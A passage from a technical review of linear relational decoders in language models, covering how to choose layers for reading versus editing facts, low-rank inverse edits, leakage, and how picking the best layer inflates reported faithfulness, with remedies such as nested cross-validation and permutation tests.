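The reverse does not hold. With three tenses, the probabilities depend only on the differences between three scores, so a probe has to match only two numbers for each sentence. It can match these exactly even if the rest of the object state depends on the sentence in a highly nonlinear way. A good probe is therefore weaker evidence of linearity than an equally good decoder for the whole object state, but it may be enough to find out whether the subject state determines the answer.

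### A first choice of object layer

The final layer is the natural choice for measuring faithfulness, and it keeps the results comparable with most published ones. A layer about 70% to 75% of the way up is a reasonable starting point for classifying subjects whose objects have several tokens. Chanin and colleagues took their object states from this range in Llama2-7b and GPT-J.

That range may be too low for other models, because the object state is only useful once information about the subject has reached it. In Agarwal's swaps on Qwen2.5-3B, this happened only at around layer 32 of 36. An object layer 70% of the way up that model would be about layer 25, where the state may still reflect mostly the relation. A layer sweep on single-token objects can test this without averaging over tokens.

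## Layers for reading and layers for editing

A layer that works well for reading a fact about the subject is often too high for editing that fact. The state at "Davis" contains more of the fact at higher layers, but changing the state there affects the answer less than it would at a low layer, because the model has already copied much of the relevant information to later positions.

### From a decoder to an edit

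To change the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", a researcher needs to know what to add to the subject state s for Miles Davis. Write s′ for Cat Stevens's subject state, and o and o′ for the two object states. The decoder's constant is the same for both musicians, so it disappears when one equation is subtracted from the other:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for the difference between the subject states gives the edit:

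Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β because larger edits worked better. The researcher then adds Δs to the state at "Davis".

The exact inverse W⁻¹ works poorly in practice because the smallest singular values of W have the largest influence on it. A singular value decomposition splits W into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures how much W stretches or shrinks the input along that direction. The inverse divides by these values, so it amplifies the directions that W shrinks most.

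For example, suppose that W has only two such pairs, with singular values 10 and 0.01. The difference o′ − o is 1 along the first output direction, which distinguishes guitars from trumpets, and 0.1 along the second, which is noise. The exact inverse turns these into:

- 1 / 10 = 0.1 along the first input direction
- 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 along the second

The noise now makes up almost the entire edit. In a perfectly linear model this would do no harm, because W would shrink the noise again. But in GPT-J the linear approximation holds only near the states of real subjects, and this edit moves the state far from them.

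A low-rank inverse keeps the largest singular values and ignores the others. In GPT-J, causality rose until the inverse kept about 256 of the 4,096 directions, then fell. Keeping too few directions loses useful information, while keeping too many adds noise to the edit because the inverse divides by small singular values. A decoder multiplies by those values instead, so faithfulness stayed stable beyond 256.

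### Comparing the edit with a real state

If the edit works as intended, s + Δs should resemble Cat Stevens's subject state. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also inserted his real state at "Davis". This substitution uses no decoder, so its success rate is an approximate upper limit for edits at that layer.

For the relations they plotted, the edit's success rate stayed close to this ceiling across GPT-J's layers, and both fell at higher layers. They also tried replacing the subject state with the object state for "guitar" or with the output head's row for that token. These controls behaved differently from the edit, which suggests that the edit does more than write the answer at the subject's position.

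The ceiling helps explain why an edit fails. If inserting the real state also fails, the layer is probably too high, or the model does not take its answer from this position. If only the edit fails, the decoder has probably found the wrong direction. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports an example of the second case from a syntax experiment. Changing a state along a direction found by a probe did not affect the model's behaviour at any strength, but inserting another sentence's real state did at certain layers.

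As with Agarwal's swaps, a high ceiling at a low layer does not show that the state already contains the fact.

### Leakage

Suppose a researcher edits the state at "Davis" after layer 15. The positions of "plays" and "the" have already attended to the original state in the layers below, so they may contain information about the trumpet. The edit doesn't remove this information, which can still influence the answer. Hernandez and colleagues call this leakage. It increases with the depth of the edit, because the later positions have attended to the original state in more layers.

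Leakage affects every method that changes a single state, including methods that insert a real state. Low causality at a high layer is therefore weak evidence against a decoder, because the edit may only have come too late.

Chanin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by editing the subject's last token at every layer. They subtract the direction v for the old object and add the direction v′ for the new one:

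change at a layer = k × (length of the state at that layer) × (v′ − v)

The strength k was 0.075 for Llama2-7b and 0.05 for GPT-J. Later positions then cannot attend to the original state at "Davis", although they can still attend to the unedited state at "Miles".

Editing at several layers can also prevent later layers from undoing the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering a model along a probe's direction at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but the effect of steering a range of layers lasted until the output. The researchers suspected that the model was repairing its own states, which is a separate problem from leakage through attention.

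The disadvantage of editing all layers is that it is harder to tell where the model uses a fact. If the answer changes, any of the edited layers could be responsible.

### The trade-off in Llama2-7b and GPT-J

Chanin and colleagues tested how the subject layer affects the two scores by finding directions at each subject layer from 10 to 21 in Llama2-7b, with the object layer fixed at 22. Classification accuracy rose up to layer 19. Causality was highest for directions from the earlier layers, even though the team applied every direction at all layers. In GPT-J, with the object layer at 20, earlier subject layers again gave better causality and lower accuracy.

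The trade-off therefore persists even when later positions cannot attend to the unedited last token. It is unclear how much leakage from that token would add to the trade-off, because the sweep was not repeated with single-layer edits.

The remaining trade-off may arise because a direction from layer 19 does not suit the layers where the model reads the subject. The all-layer edit adds the same direction at every layer, including layer 5, where the state may encode the fact differently. Fitting a separate direction for each layer would test this. Alternatively, the layer-19 direction may capture information that the state contains but the model no longer uses.

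Chanin and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to enrichment. But some of the gain may come from an easier approximation, because the Jacobian spans 12 layers when the subject layer is 10 and only one when it is 21. Training a support vector machine at each of the same subject layers would help separate the two effects.

### Reading and steering in newer models

Newer experiments also find that reading and editing can work best at different layers, but which of those layers comes first varies. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. They measured reading by how well probes recognised an emotion, and steering by how much adding a direction changed the emotion of the model's text.

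| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a direction for joy at layer 27 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. The increase was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.55 at four layers together. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report between reading and steering layers compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. Between the single layers, the gap is about sevenfold. The layer 18 result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 0.31, though a larger sweep gave a similar increase of 0.19.

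The steering layers in these models lie between 48% and 74% of the way up, higher than the layers that worked for facts in GPT-J. This could be because Wang and colleagues keep adding the direction as the model generates text, whereas a factual edit has to change the subject's state before attention copies the fact elsewhere. Their range is therefore a poor guide to choosing layers for editing facts.

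*What's in a Name?* (2026) studied a task closer to relation decoding, in which models infer what a drug does from part of its name. Steering along a direction trained at layer 8 changed 84% of answers in one set of examples and 76% in another set steered the opposite way. A direction from layer 23 had almost no effect, but the researchers had picked that layer as a control because they knew its causal effects were weak. The result therefore confirms a difference between depths but does not show where the effect disappears.

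Probe accuracy sometimes doesn't indicate which layer to edit. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, largely because the tasks used different words. Edits, however, worked best around layer 5.

The best layers for reading and editing differ in some models but not in others. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared language models that generate text by diffusion. MDLM was easiest to read at layer 8 but easiest to steer at layers 5 to 7. SEDD showed no such split. Steering it at layers 8 to 10 shifted the outputs by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7. The paper suggests that the difference between the models comes from how they were trained.

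### What successful edits say about a decoder

Although the best layers for decoding and editing differ, relations that are easy to decode also tend to be easy to edit. Hernandez and colleagues compared the decoding score (faithfulness) with the editing score (causality) across relations in GPT-J. The correlation was 0.84 when they chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to maximize causality, and 0.74 when they chose them to maximize faithfulness. They attribute part of the difference to leakage, since the most faithful layer can be too high for an edit. With settings chosen for causality, the correlation was 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B.

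The 0.84 is a best case because they also chose the scale factor β to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. At β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. The correlation is also calculated across relations, so differences in difficulty could explain part of it. A relation with only two possible answers may be easier both to decode and to edit, even if the decoder describes the model's computation poorly.

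Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, with averages of 0.81 and 0.59. For people's occupations, edits succeeded in 55% to 58% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the decoder matched the model in only 41% to 46%. There are two reasons why an edit may be easier:

- It uses the difference between two object states, so errors in the decoder's constant cancel out.
- GPT-J's own remaining layers produce the answer after the edit, whereas a decoder has to replace them with one matrix.

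A successful edit shows that the directions found using W affect the answer, but not that an affine map is a good description of everything the model does between the two states.

An LRE should have some success at editing because its matrix comes from the model's derivatives, and the low-rank inverse keeps the directions to which the output responds most strongly. Edits are a stricter test for a regression or a support vector machine, which could have learned a pattern in the states that the model does not use.

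High faithfulness alone has the opposite weakness, because a decoder can recover a fact from a late state that the model no longer uses. Claiming that a decoder shows how the model works requires both faithfulness and causality to be high at the same layer. Taking faithfulness from layer 17 and causality from layer 6 would combine evidence about two different decoders.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, also chose a single layer. They fitted LREs for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models. When the two scores favoured different layers, they used the layer with the higher causality score because they saw no sense in fitting a separate LRE for each score.

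They also rely more on causality when they compare versions of a model from different stages of training. Early in training, a model may give the same answer for most subjects. A decoder that always returns this answer would be highly faithful, but it would provide no direction for changing the answer. Choosing by causality favours low layers, however, so the reported faithfulness can understate how well a higher layer would decode the relation.

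### Combining several layers

Chanin and colleagues suspect that the trade-off comes from using a single pair of layers, and suggest combining directions from several. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested such a combination on other tasks, including detecting hallucinations. They train a classifier at every layer and take one or more directions from it. They then measure how far each layer's state points along its directions, and train a final classifier on all these measurements.

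The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B when both steps use linear regression, the version closest to a linear decoder.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, best single layer | Accuracy, all layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general questions | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

Combining layers helped on three of the four benchmarks. The loss on HaluEval-Wild may be due to chance, because each test set had only 50 questions.

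A similar decoder for facts could use the subject's states at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 together. This might help when the model completes some subjects' facts earlier than others, as Hochman and colleagues found. But it would have four times as many inputs as a single-layer decoder, so training it would require more subjects than many relations have. Beaglehole and colleagues classify whole texts, so their gains may not carry over to relation decoding.

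One approach to steering fits a separate direction at each layer and adds it there, which avoids applying a late direction to early states. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses one layer for detection and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering. The researchers choose the detection layer by how well it detects the behaviour, and the block by how strongly edits there change the output. They steer with a block because the causal effect was spread over several layers.

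Editing at several layers also requires choosing a strength, and tuning it on the same edits that a study reports would inflate their success rate. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) avoids this when it replaces one concept with another. It measures how strongly the new concept appears in an unedited prompt about that concept, then writes the concept into the prompt being edited at that strength. It also tests deleting the old concept and adding the new one separately, to show whether the edit needs both.

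### Which layer to use

The best layer for monitoring is one where decoding works well on new subjects, even if edits there have no effect. This layer is usually in the middle or upper part of the model. A monitor shows what information is available in the state and does not predict the model's answer. It may be most useful when the state contains a fact that the model is not about to output, as when GPT-J repeated a falsehood about England's capital.

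To explain how a model reaches an answer, a researcher should choose a subject layer below the point where inserting another subject's real state stops working. The researcher can find this point before fitting any decoder. In Llama-3-8B, Agarwal's swaps stopped working at around layers 20 to 22, so layer 16 is a reasonable candidate and layer 24 is too high. The best of the remaining layers has high faithfulness and edits that work nearly as well as inserting real states.

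Researchers should choose the layer to edit by testing edits at a range of layers, since the layer with the best decoding score may not be the best one to edit. In a model like GPT-J, the range should include the lower 40% of the layers. If no single layer works well, a block of neighbouring layers may, but the researcher should check what else the edit changes. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy at four layers, its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 5.62 to 8.39.

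## How picking the best layer inflates reported faithfulness

A layer sweep produces one faithfulness score per layer. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest score and reports that same score, some of the layer's lead over the others is luck, and the decoder will usually do worse on new subjects. Choosing the layer, or any other setting, on the same test subjects used for the reported score is called in-sample selection. It typically raises the score by a few percentage points for a relation with hundreds of test subjects, and can raise it by more than ten for a relation with two dozen, such as countries and their capitals.

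### Why the highest score is too high

A layer's true faithfulness is the share of subjects the decoder would get right if it were tested on an unlimited number of similar subjects. The measured score differs from this by some error, because only a few subjects are tested. If the layer is fixed in advance, the error averages out to zero across repeated tests. The highest score in a sweep tends to be too high, because a layer is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

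Suppose that true faithfulness is 0.60 at all six layers of a sweep, that there are ten test subjects, and that the six scores are independent. The number of correct subjects at each layer then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin:

- One layer gets at most seven subjects right with probability 0.833.
- All six layers stay at seven or below with probability 0.833⁶ = 0.33.
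- In the other 67% of sweeps, at least one layer scores 80% or more.

The highest score among the six layers averages 0.79 over all possible outcomes, although no layer's true faithfulness is above 0.60. If the researcher also tries six values of the scale factor β at each layer, the highest of the 36 scores averages 0.90.

Assuming that layers succeed or fail independently overstates the inflation. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and their decoders are tested on the same subjects, so they mostly succeed and fail together. If the correlation between any two layers is 0.8, their results differ on about one subject in ten, compared with nearly half if they were independent. With that correlation, the best of six layers scores about 0.69 on average when tested on ten subjects.

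| Test subjects | One layer, fixed in advance | Best of 6 layers, correlation 0.8 | Best of 6 independent layers | Best of 36 independent settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The column for correlated layers treats the scores as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation with ten subjects. Under that assumption, the average of the best score is

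p + m × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

where p is the true faithfulness, n the number of test subjects and ρ the correlation between settings. The number m is the average of the highest of several independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.27 for six draws and 2.12 for 36. For ten subjects and six layers, the formula gives 0.60 + 1.27 × 0.155 × 0.447 = 0.69.

According to the formula, the bias depends more on the number of subjects than on the number of settings. Trying 36 settings instead of six increases the bias by about two thirds, while testing on six times as many subjects cuts it by about 60%. Sweeping every layer of a deep model is therefore fairly harmless for a relation with many subjects, but even a coarse sweep can give misleading results for a relation with few.

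These figures all assume that the layers are equally good, so chance alone decides which one is picked. If one layer has a true faithfulness of 0.90 and the other five have 0.30, the good layer almost always scores highest, and the best score still averages 0.90 on ten subjects. Real sweeps fall between these cases, because chance affects which layer on a plateau scores highest, even when the layers outside it are too poor to be picked.

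In-sample selection raises scores on average, so it cannot explain why a decoder fails at every setting. For the relation between companies and their CEOs on OLMo-3-7B, the best of 36 settings reached only 5%. An unbiased estimate would probably be no higher, which makes the negative result more convincing.

Other fields have the same problem. Neuroscientists sometimes picked the brain regions that responded most strongly in a set of scans and then measured the response in those same scans. *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this double dipping. Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied the equivalent problem in machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* and found that the bias from tuning a classifier's settings can be as large as the differences between the learning algorithms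 researchers want to compare.

### Which comparisons the bias distorts

Suppose two relations both have a true faithfulness of 0.60, but one has 24 subjects and the other 950. With 36 settings and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 0.69 for the small relation and 0.62 for the large one. The small one looks seven or eight points more linear because of its size alone. In the standard dataset, most relations about countries are small and many relations about people are large, so the bias could make relations about countries look more linear than those about people.

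Comparing the best layer with the embedding also favors the best layer, because its score is the highest of many while the embedding has only one. This matters little when the gap is 25 points on thousands of subjects, but a gap of five points on 24 countries could be entirely due to selection. The same bias arises when one decoding method is tested at every layer and another at only one.

Selection can also favour relations whose answers are easy to guess, because their scores are higher even without luck. This is a separate source of inflation that choosing the layer on different subjects does not remove.

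### When a separate layer for each relation is justified

It is reasonable to use a different layer for each relation, because facts can become readable at different depths. The best layer for decoding capitals may not be the best for athletes' sports. In the example with six equal layers, choosing the layer with the highest score does not make the decoder worse, since its true faithfulness is 0.60 at every layer. However, it is a mistake to report 0.79 as the faithfulness to expect on new athletes.

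Picking the best layer can improve the decoder and still inflate its reported score. Suppose that layer 14 has a true faithfulness of 0.60 and layer 17 has 0.65. A sweep on 24 subjects will often correctly pick layer 17 but report a faithfulness of about 0.70. Of that 0.10 increase over layer 14's true faithfulness, up to 0.05 is real and the rest is due to chance.

Claims about which layer is best need further evidence. If the best layer is 17 for one relation and 11 for another, the two relations may differ, or faithfulness may vary so little across layers that the peaks fell in different places by chance. A simple check is to repeat the selection on random halves of each relation's subjects. If the best layers for two halves of one relation are as far apart as those for the two relations, the difference between the relations is weak evidence that the model handles them differently.

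### How three studies chose their settings

Published studies differ in how freely they tuned their decoders and in which score they tried to maximise.

| Study | Tuned for each relation | Shared by all relations | Score that guided the layer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Subject layer, rank of the inverse | β | Causality |
| Rohweder and colleagues | Subject layer, β | None of the tuned settings | Faithfulness |
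| Chanin and colleagues | None | Subject layer, object layer, rank, edit strength | Not stated |

Hernandez and colleagues reported both causality and faithfulness at the layer with the highest causality. This choice favours layers whose causality scores are high by chance. It inflates faithfulness only to the extent that those layers also have high faithfulness scores by chance. This probably happens to some extent, because a subject whose fact is easy to decode may also be easy to edit.

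If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, this indirect bias is half as large as the bias from selecting on faithfulness directly. In the example with ten subjects and six independent layers, reported faithfulness would be about 0.70, compared with 0.79 under direct selection. The relevant correlation is between errors at the same layer of the same relation, not the 0.84 correlation across relations.

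Choosing the layer by causality also pushes reported faithfulness down, because it favours low layers. The average faithfulness of 0.59 in GPT-J may therefore understate what an LRE can achieve at its best layer. Nothing similar offsets the inflation in the average causality of 0.81, because both tuned settings were chosen to maximise causality.

How much inflation remains depends on whether the search used the same subjects as the reported scores. Neither the paper's description of the grid search nor the README in the code repository that Hernandez and colleagues released mentions a separate set of subjects for tuning, though the subjects may still have differed. Unsigned working notes titled *Explain/get rid of β*, which appear to come from the same project, list a completed task to choose the settings on some trials and report the results of others.

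Even if the layer had been chosen on some trials and faithfulness measured on others, the two sets of trials would still have shared many test subjects. Each of the 24 trials draws eight fitting examples from the same pool and tests on the rest. With a pool of 24 countries, each trial tests 16, and two random trials share about 11 of those 16 on average (16 × 16/24 = 10.7). Averaging over trials reduces the effect of which examples were used for fitting, but the pool still contains the same 24 countries. In GPT-J, 22 of the 46 relations have fewer than 30 test subjects that the model answers correctly, so this matters for about half of the relations.

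The choice of β is less of a concern, although Hernandez and colleagues chose it to maximise a correlation that they report. That correlation is 0.83 at β = 2.0 and 0.84 at both 2.25 and 2.5, so a slightly different choice would have given almost the same result. Because all 46 relations share a single β, tuning it can also fit little of the chance variation in any one relation.

Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β and chose the one with the highest faithfulness on the same subjects they used for scoring. They call the result an "in-sample estimate" and state that it does not establish performance on held-out subjects. Low values of β usually do badly, so fewer than 36 combinations will have had a realistic chance of being chosen. Still, this protocol selects directly on the reported score, whereas selecting by causality does so only indirectly.

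They say they follow the protocol of Hernandez and colleagues, which they describe as fitting β together with the layer for each relation. But the original paper says that β has one value per model. The difference may come from an earlier version of the method, because the working notes include a completed task about making β a global constant. β was therefore more flexible for OLMo-3-7B than for GPT-J, which could explain part of any difference in faithfulness between them.

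Their scores also include subjects that helped to build the decoder. The set-up uses eight subjects as solved examples and another eight to estimate the matrix and constant, which leaves only eight of the 24 countries unused. The reported score for largest cities is 0.92, which matches 22 out of 24 but no possible score out of eight. This is consistent with their statement that they score every subject. A country among the solved examples is an especially easy test if the example stays in the prompt, because the prompt then contains the answer.

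The paper marks five relations as having fewer than ten test items: countries' languages, largest cities and capitals, bands' lead singers, and the gender of first names. Of the 19 first names, 16 are used as examples or references, leaving only three for testing. Scores for these relations may be well above what a decoder would achieve on new subjects. Without rerunning the experiment, it is hard to tell how much of any inflation comes from picking the best layer and how much from reusing subjects the decoder was fitted on.

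These problems affect the paper's main result less. Rohweder and colleagues use an entity lens to predict which relations will be faithful. The lens reads out what the model associates with a subject, without using any information about the relation. Its score correlates with faithfulness at 0.74 across the 28 relations. The lens reads every relation at layer 17, so luck in the 36-way search cannot directly improve the correlation. It may do so indirectly, because the five relations with the highest lens scores all have 27 subjects or fewer, and faithfulness is most inflated for small relations. But the correlation uses only the order of the relations, so a few points of inflation would probably change it little.

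They disclose another overlap between tuning and test data, in the experiment that swapped matrices between decoders for capitals and largest cities. They set β to 3 after looking at an earlier version of the analysis, which used 12 countries, and seven of those are among the 22 in the final test. All the variants compared use the same β, so this choice could more easily raise the overall number of correct capitals than produce the pattern across variants.

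Chanin and colleagues used the same pair of layers for every relation in a model, so no relation's score could be inflated by choosing a layer that happened to do well on that relation. They also dropped relations with fewer than five test subjects. They tried edit strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005, and they do not describe separate data for choosing the edit strength, the layers or the rank. But these choices are based on more than 3,000 test subjects in Llama2-7b. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, picking the best of 12 equally good and independent layers would raise the score by less than two percentage points.

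The rival classifier, a support vector machine, had to use the same subject layer as the main method. If that layer suits the main method better, the choice of layer explains some of its lead of 0.81 to 0.73 on Llama2-7b. Using the same layer for both is a fair test of which method extracts more from a given vector. To test which is the better classifier overall, researchers would need to sweep the layers separately for each method on tuning subjects, then compare the two methods on new subjects.

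The results on GPT-J also show why relying on a single split is risky. Chanin and colleagues tested the difference in accuracy separately for each seed, because subjects recur across splits and pooling the splits would count some subjects twice. Their method was more accurate with one seed, by 0.825 to 0.793 (p = 0.007), but the support vector machine was more accurate with another, by 0.816 to 0.784 (p = 0.008). A researcher who reported only the more favourable split could have claimed a significant advantage for either method.

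Picking the best layer separately in each run and then averaging the scores makes the bias larger. Suppose layer 5 scores 0.90 in one run and 0.80 in the next, while layer 6 scores 0.80 and then 0.90. Each layer averages 0.85, but the average of the two best scores is 0.90. Xia and Kalita calculated their figures for word forms this way. Averaging each layer's scores across runs before choosing a layer would have reduced the bias but not removed it.

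### Fixing or choosing the layer without the test subjects

The remedy that needs the least data and computation is to choose the layer before looking at any scores. Lu and colleagues do this by reading the subject at the middle layer of each model. This avoids selecting among layers, leaves every subject available for fitting or testing, and means an LRE needs Jacobians at only one layer. However, the fixed layer may suit some relations poorly, so a low score can mean either that the relation is hard to decode or that the layer is wrong.

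The rule for choosing a layer must not depend on the scores that will be reported. For example, a study of OLMo-3-7B can fix a middle layer in advance based on work on GPT-J. If the researcher instead picks a middle layer because it scored best in a sweep on OLMo-3-7B, the layer was not fixed in advance, even if it is then used for every relation. Selecting one layer across 28 relations causes much less bias than selecting a layer within a single relation, but the layer should still be described as chosen from the data.

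For relations with many subjects, researchers can choose the layer using one group of subjects and compute the reported score on a separate, final group. They also have to use the first group to choose every other tuned setting, including β, the rank of the inverse and the prompt template. The solved examples have to come from outside the final group.

GPT-J correctly names the sport of about 244 athletes besides those used for fitting. If we use 80 of them to choose the layer, 164 are left for measuring the reported faithfulness. At a faithfulness of 0.78, this raises the standard error only slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points. For capitals, the 16 countries left after fitting would split into eight for choosing the layer and eight for the report. Each country would then account for 12.5 percentage points of its group's score, so the choice of layer would be as noisy as the reported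 faithfulness.

### Nested cross-validation for small relations

Cross-validation uses subjects more economically by letting them take turns in the test group. Ordinary cross-validation is not enough here. If a researcher averages each layer's score over all the folds and then reports the highest average, every subject has still helped to choose the layer. Nested cross-validation repeats the choice inside each fold, without the subjects held out for testing. For 24 countries, it could work like this:

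1. Set four countries aside to serve as solved examples in every prompt, and never score them.
2. Divide the other 20 into five groups of four.
3. Hold out one group. Of the remaining 16 countries, use eight to fit a decoder at every layer and the other eight to choose the layer.
4. Score the decoder from the chosen layer on the four countries held out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other groups, and average the 20 results.

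Each of the 20 countries is scored exactly once, using a decoder whose layer was chosen without data from that country. If β is also tuned, the layer and β are chosen together in step 3. Splitting the 16 countries in several ways makes the choice in step 3 less noisy.

The computation is manageable if the researcher saves the Jacobians. A sweep over six layers with eight reference countries needs 48 of them, and the nested version needs 120, one for each of the 20 countries at each layer. The folds can reuse them because all prompts contain the same four solved examples. In GPT-J, 120 Jacobians take up about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For comparison, Rohweder and colleagues report that all their experiments on seven models take about 35 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

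Different folds may choose different layers, so the final score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any one layer works. To get a decoder for actual use, the researcher repeats the selection on all the countries and reports the nested score as the decoder's expected faithfulness. If the folds choose layers as far apart as 5, 17 and 23, the data do not determine a best layer, and a fixed middle layer would be simpler.

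Nested cross-validation removes the upward bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few countries. With 20 results and a faithfulness of 0.60, the standard error is 11 percentage points. The estimate may also be slightly too low, because each fold chooses its layer using fewer subjects than the final decoder will have.

### Choosing the layer on other relations

Another option for small relations is to choose the layer using all the other relations. To score capitals, for instance, the researcher takes the layer with the highest average faithfulness on the other 27 relations and applies it without further tuning. Every country not used in fitting is then available for the test. The drawback is that this layer may not be the best one for capitals.

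Relations that share subjects should stay on the same side of this split. The capital and largest-city relations share many countries, and the mother and father relations share 748 people. If the largest-city relation is used to choose the layer for capitals, quirks of the shared countries can still influence the choice. Leaving out every relation about countries avoids this but makes the choice depend even more on relations about people.

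Rohweder and colleagues used this kind of split to choose between two versions of their entity lens, one of which had a constant term and therefore needed a value of β. In each of 2,000 random splits, they chose β on 15 relations and tested it on the other 13. The version with a tuned β beat the simpler one in only 1% of the splits, so they dropped both the constant and β. This is better than keeping a setting that does not help on new relations and correcting for its bias afterwards.

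### Publishing the whole curve

Plotting the score at every layer requires no further model runs once the sweep is done, and shows readers how much the choice of layer matters. If faithfulness is 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.60 at four neighbouring layers, it is safer to report "about 0.60 in the middle layers" than 0.63 at the third. A single layer at 0.75 between neighbours at 0.55 is suspicious, since one layer rarely changes a hidden state that much. Valer and colleagues report results across layers in this way, and also across different wordings of the question.

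The highest point on the curve is still biased upward, and error bars on separate layers can mislead because all layers are tested on the same subjects. Comparing two layers on the subjects where they disagree is more informative. If layer 17 is right on three countries that layer 14 gets wrong, and layer 14 is right on one that layer 17 gets wrong, only those four countries distinguish them. If the layers were equally good, four disagreements would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. If all the disagreements favor the same layer, it takes six to bring this probability below 5%, and even that threshold is too lenient if the researcher picked layer 17 for its high score.

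Papers should be equally open about how they chose other settings. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 on Qwen3-8B with the original prompt for their entity lens. They then tried variations and adopted one that starts with a line break, which raised the correlation to 0.66. The line break makes the subject's hidden state smaller, but they added it after seeing the low result. Their paper lists eight prompts with correlations from 0.24 to 0.73, so readers can see that the adopted prompt did not score highest and that the result depends heavily on the wording.

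### Testing the maximum against shuffled answers

If a study has already used all of its subjects to choose the layer, a permutation test can still show whether the best score is higher than chance would produce. The researcher keeps the decoder's outputs at every layer but randomly reassigns the model's answers among the test subjects, so that Miles Davis might receive "guitar" and Cat Stevens "trumpet". The researcher then scores every layer against the same reassigned answers, records the highest score, and repeats the process with a new reassignment at least 1,000 times.

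The real maximum has to be compared with these shuffled maxima, because the average shuffled score at one layer doesn't account for picking the best layer. For example, if decoders at six layers guess independently between two equally common answers for ten subjects, each decoder averages 50%, but the best of the six averages 70%. A best score of 70% would therefore be no evidence that the decoder uses any information about the subjects.

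If 12 of 1,000 shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013. The test must include every setting the researcher tried, so a search over six layers and six values of β must take the maximum over all 36 combinations for each shuffle. Correlation between settings needs no separate correction, because the shuffled scores come from the same decoder outputs.

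Shuffling the answers after fitting takes almost no computation because the decoders don't have to be refit. It is valid only if the test subjects were not used to fit them. Otherwise the decoders may have learned the real subject-answer pairs, and the researcher has to shuffle the answers before fitting and repeat the entire layer sweep for each shuffle. That is practical for regression but slow for an LRE.

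A low p-value shows that at least one setting matches answers to subjects better than chance. It does not correct the reported faithfulness or show that the winning layer is better than its neighbours. In the example with six equal layers, the test could correctly reject chance even though the reported score was 0.79 and the true score was 0.60.

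## Checking that a high score comes from the subject

A decoder can score well on new subjects while using very little information from the subject state. If most musicians in the test set play the guitar, a decoder that returns "guitar" for everyone scores well at every layer. This can happen even when the researcher chose the layer using separate subjects, so the chosen layer needs further checks.

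### Comparing with a default answer

Lu and colleagues warn that faithfulness can be inflated when the model and the decoder both keep returning the same common token for a relation. They measured how much this adds in four instruction-tuned models:

1. They put eight solved examples in front of each query.
2. They fitted an affine map from the subject state at the middle layer to the state from which the model predicts the answer.
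3. They fitted and tested this map only on subjects for which the model's first token was correct.
4. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the subject and always returns the model's most frequent top token among the fitting subjects.

| Model | Faithfulness | Always the most common token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.527 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.564 | 0.199 | 0.365 |
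| Mistral-7B | 0.542 | 0.198 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.548 | 0.199 | 0.349 |

A fixed guess therefore achieves more than a third of the average faithfulness in each model. The default token has to come from the subjects used for fitting, as it does here, because choosing the most common answer among the test subjects would give the baseline access to information that the decoder lacks.

The default does much better than its average of 0.2 on some relations. For people's universities, always returning "University" matches OLMo-3-7B's top token for 54 of 91 people, or 59%, and the LRE that Rohweder and colleagues fitted for this relation also has a faithfulness of 0.59. A researcher could score the other 37 people separately to check whether the LRE returns "University" for everyone. The relation between first names and gender has the same problem. The LRE matched the model on 10 of 19 names,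 but if the model gives only two answers, always returning the more common one would also match at least 10.

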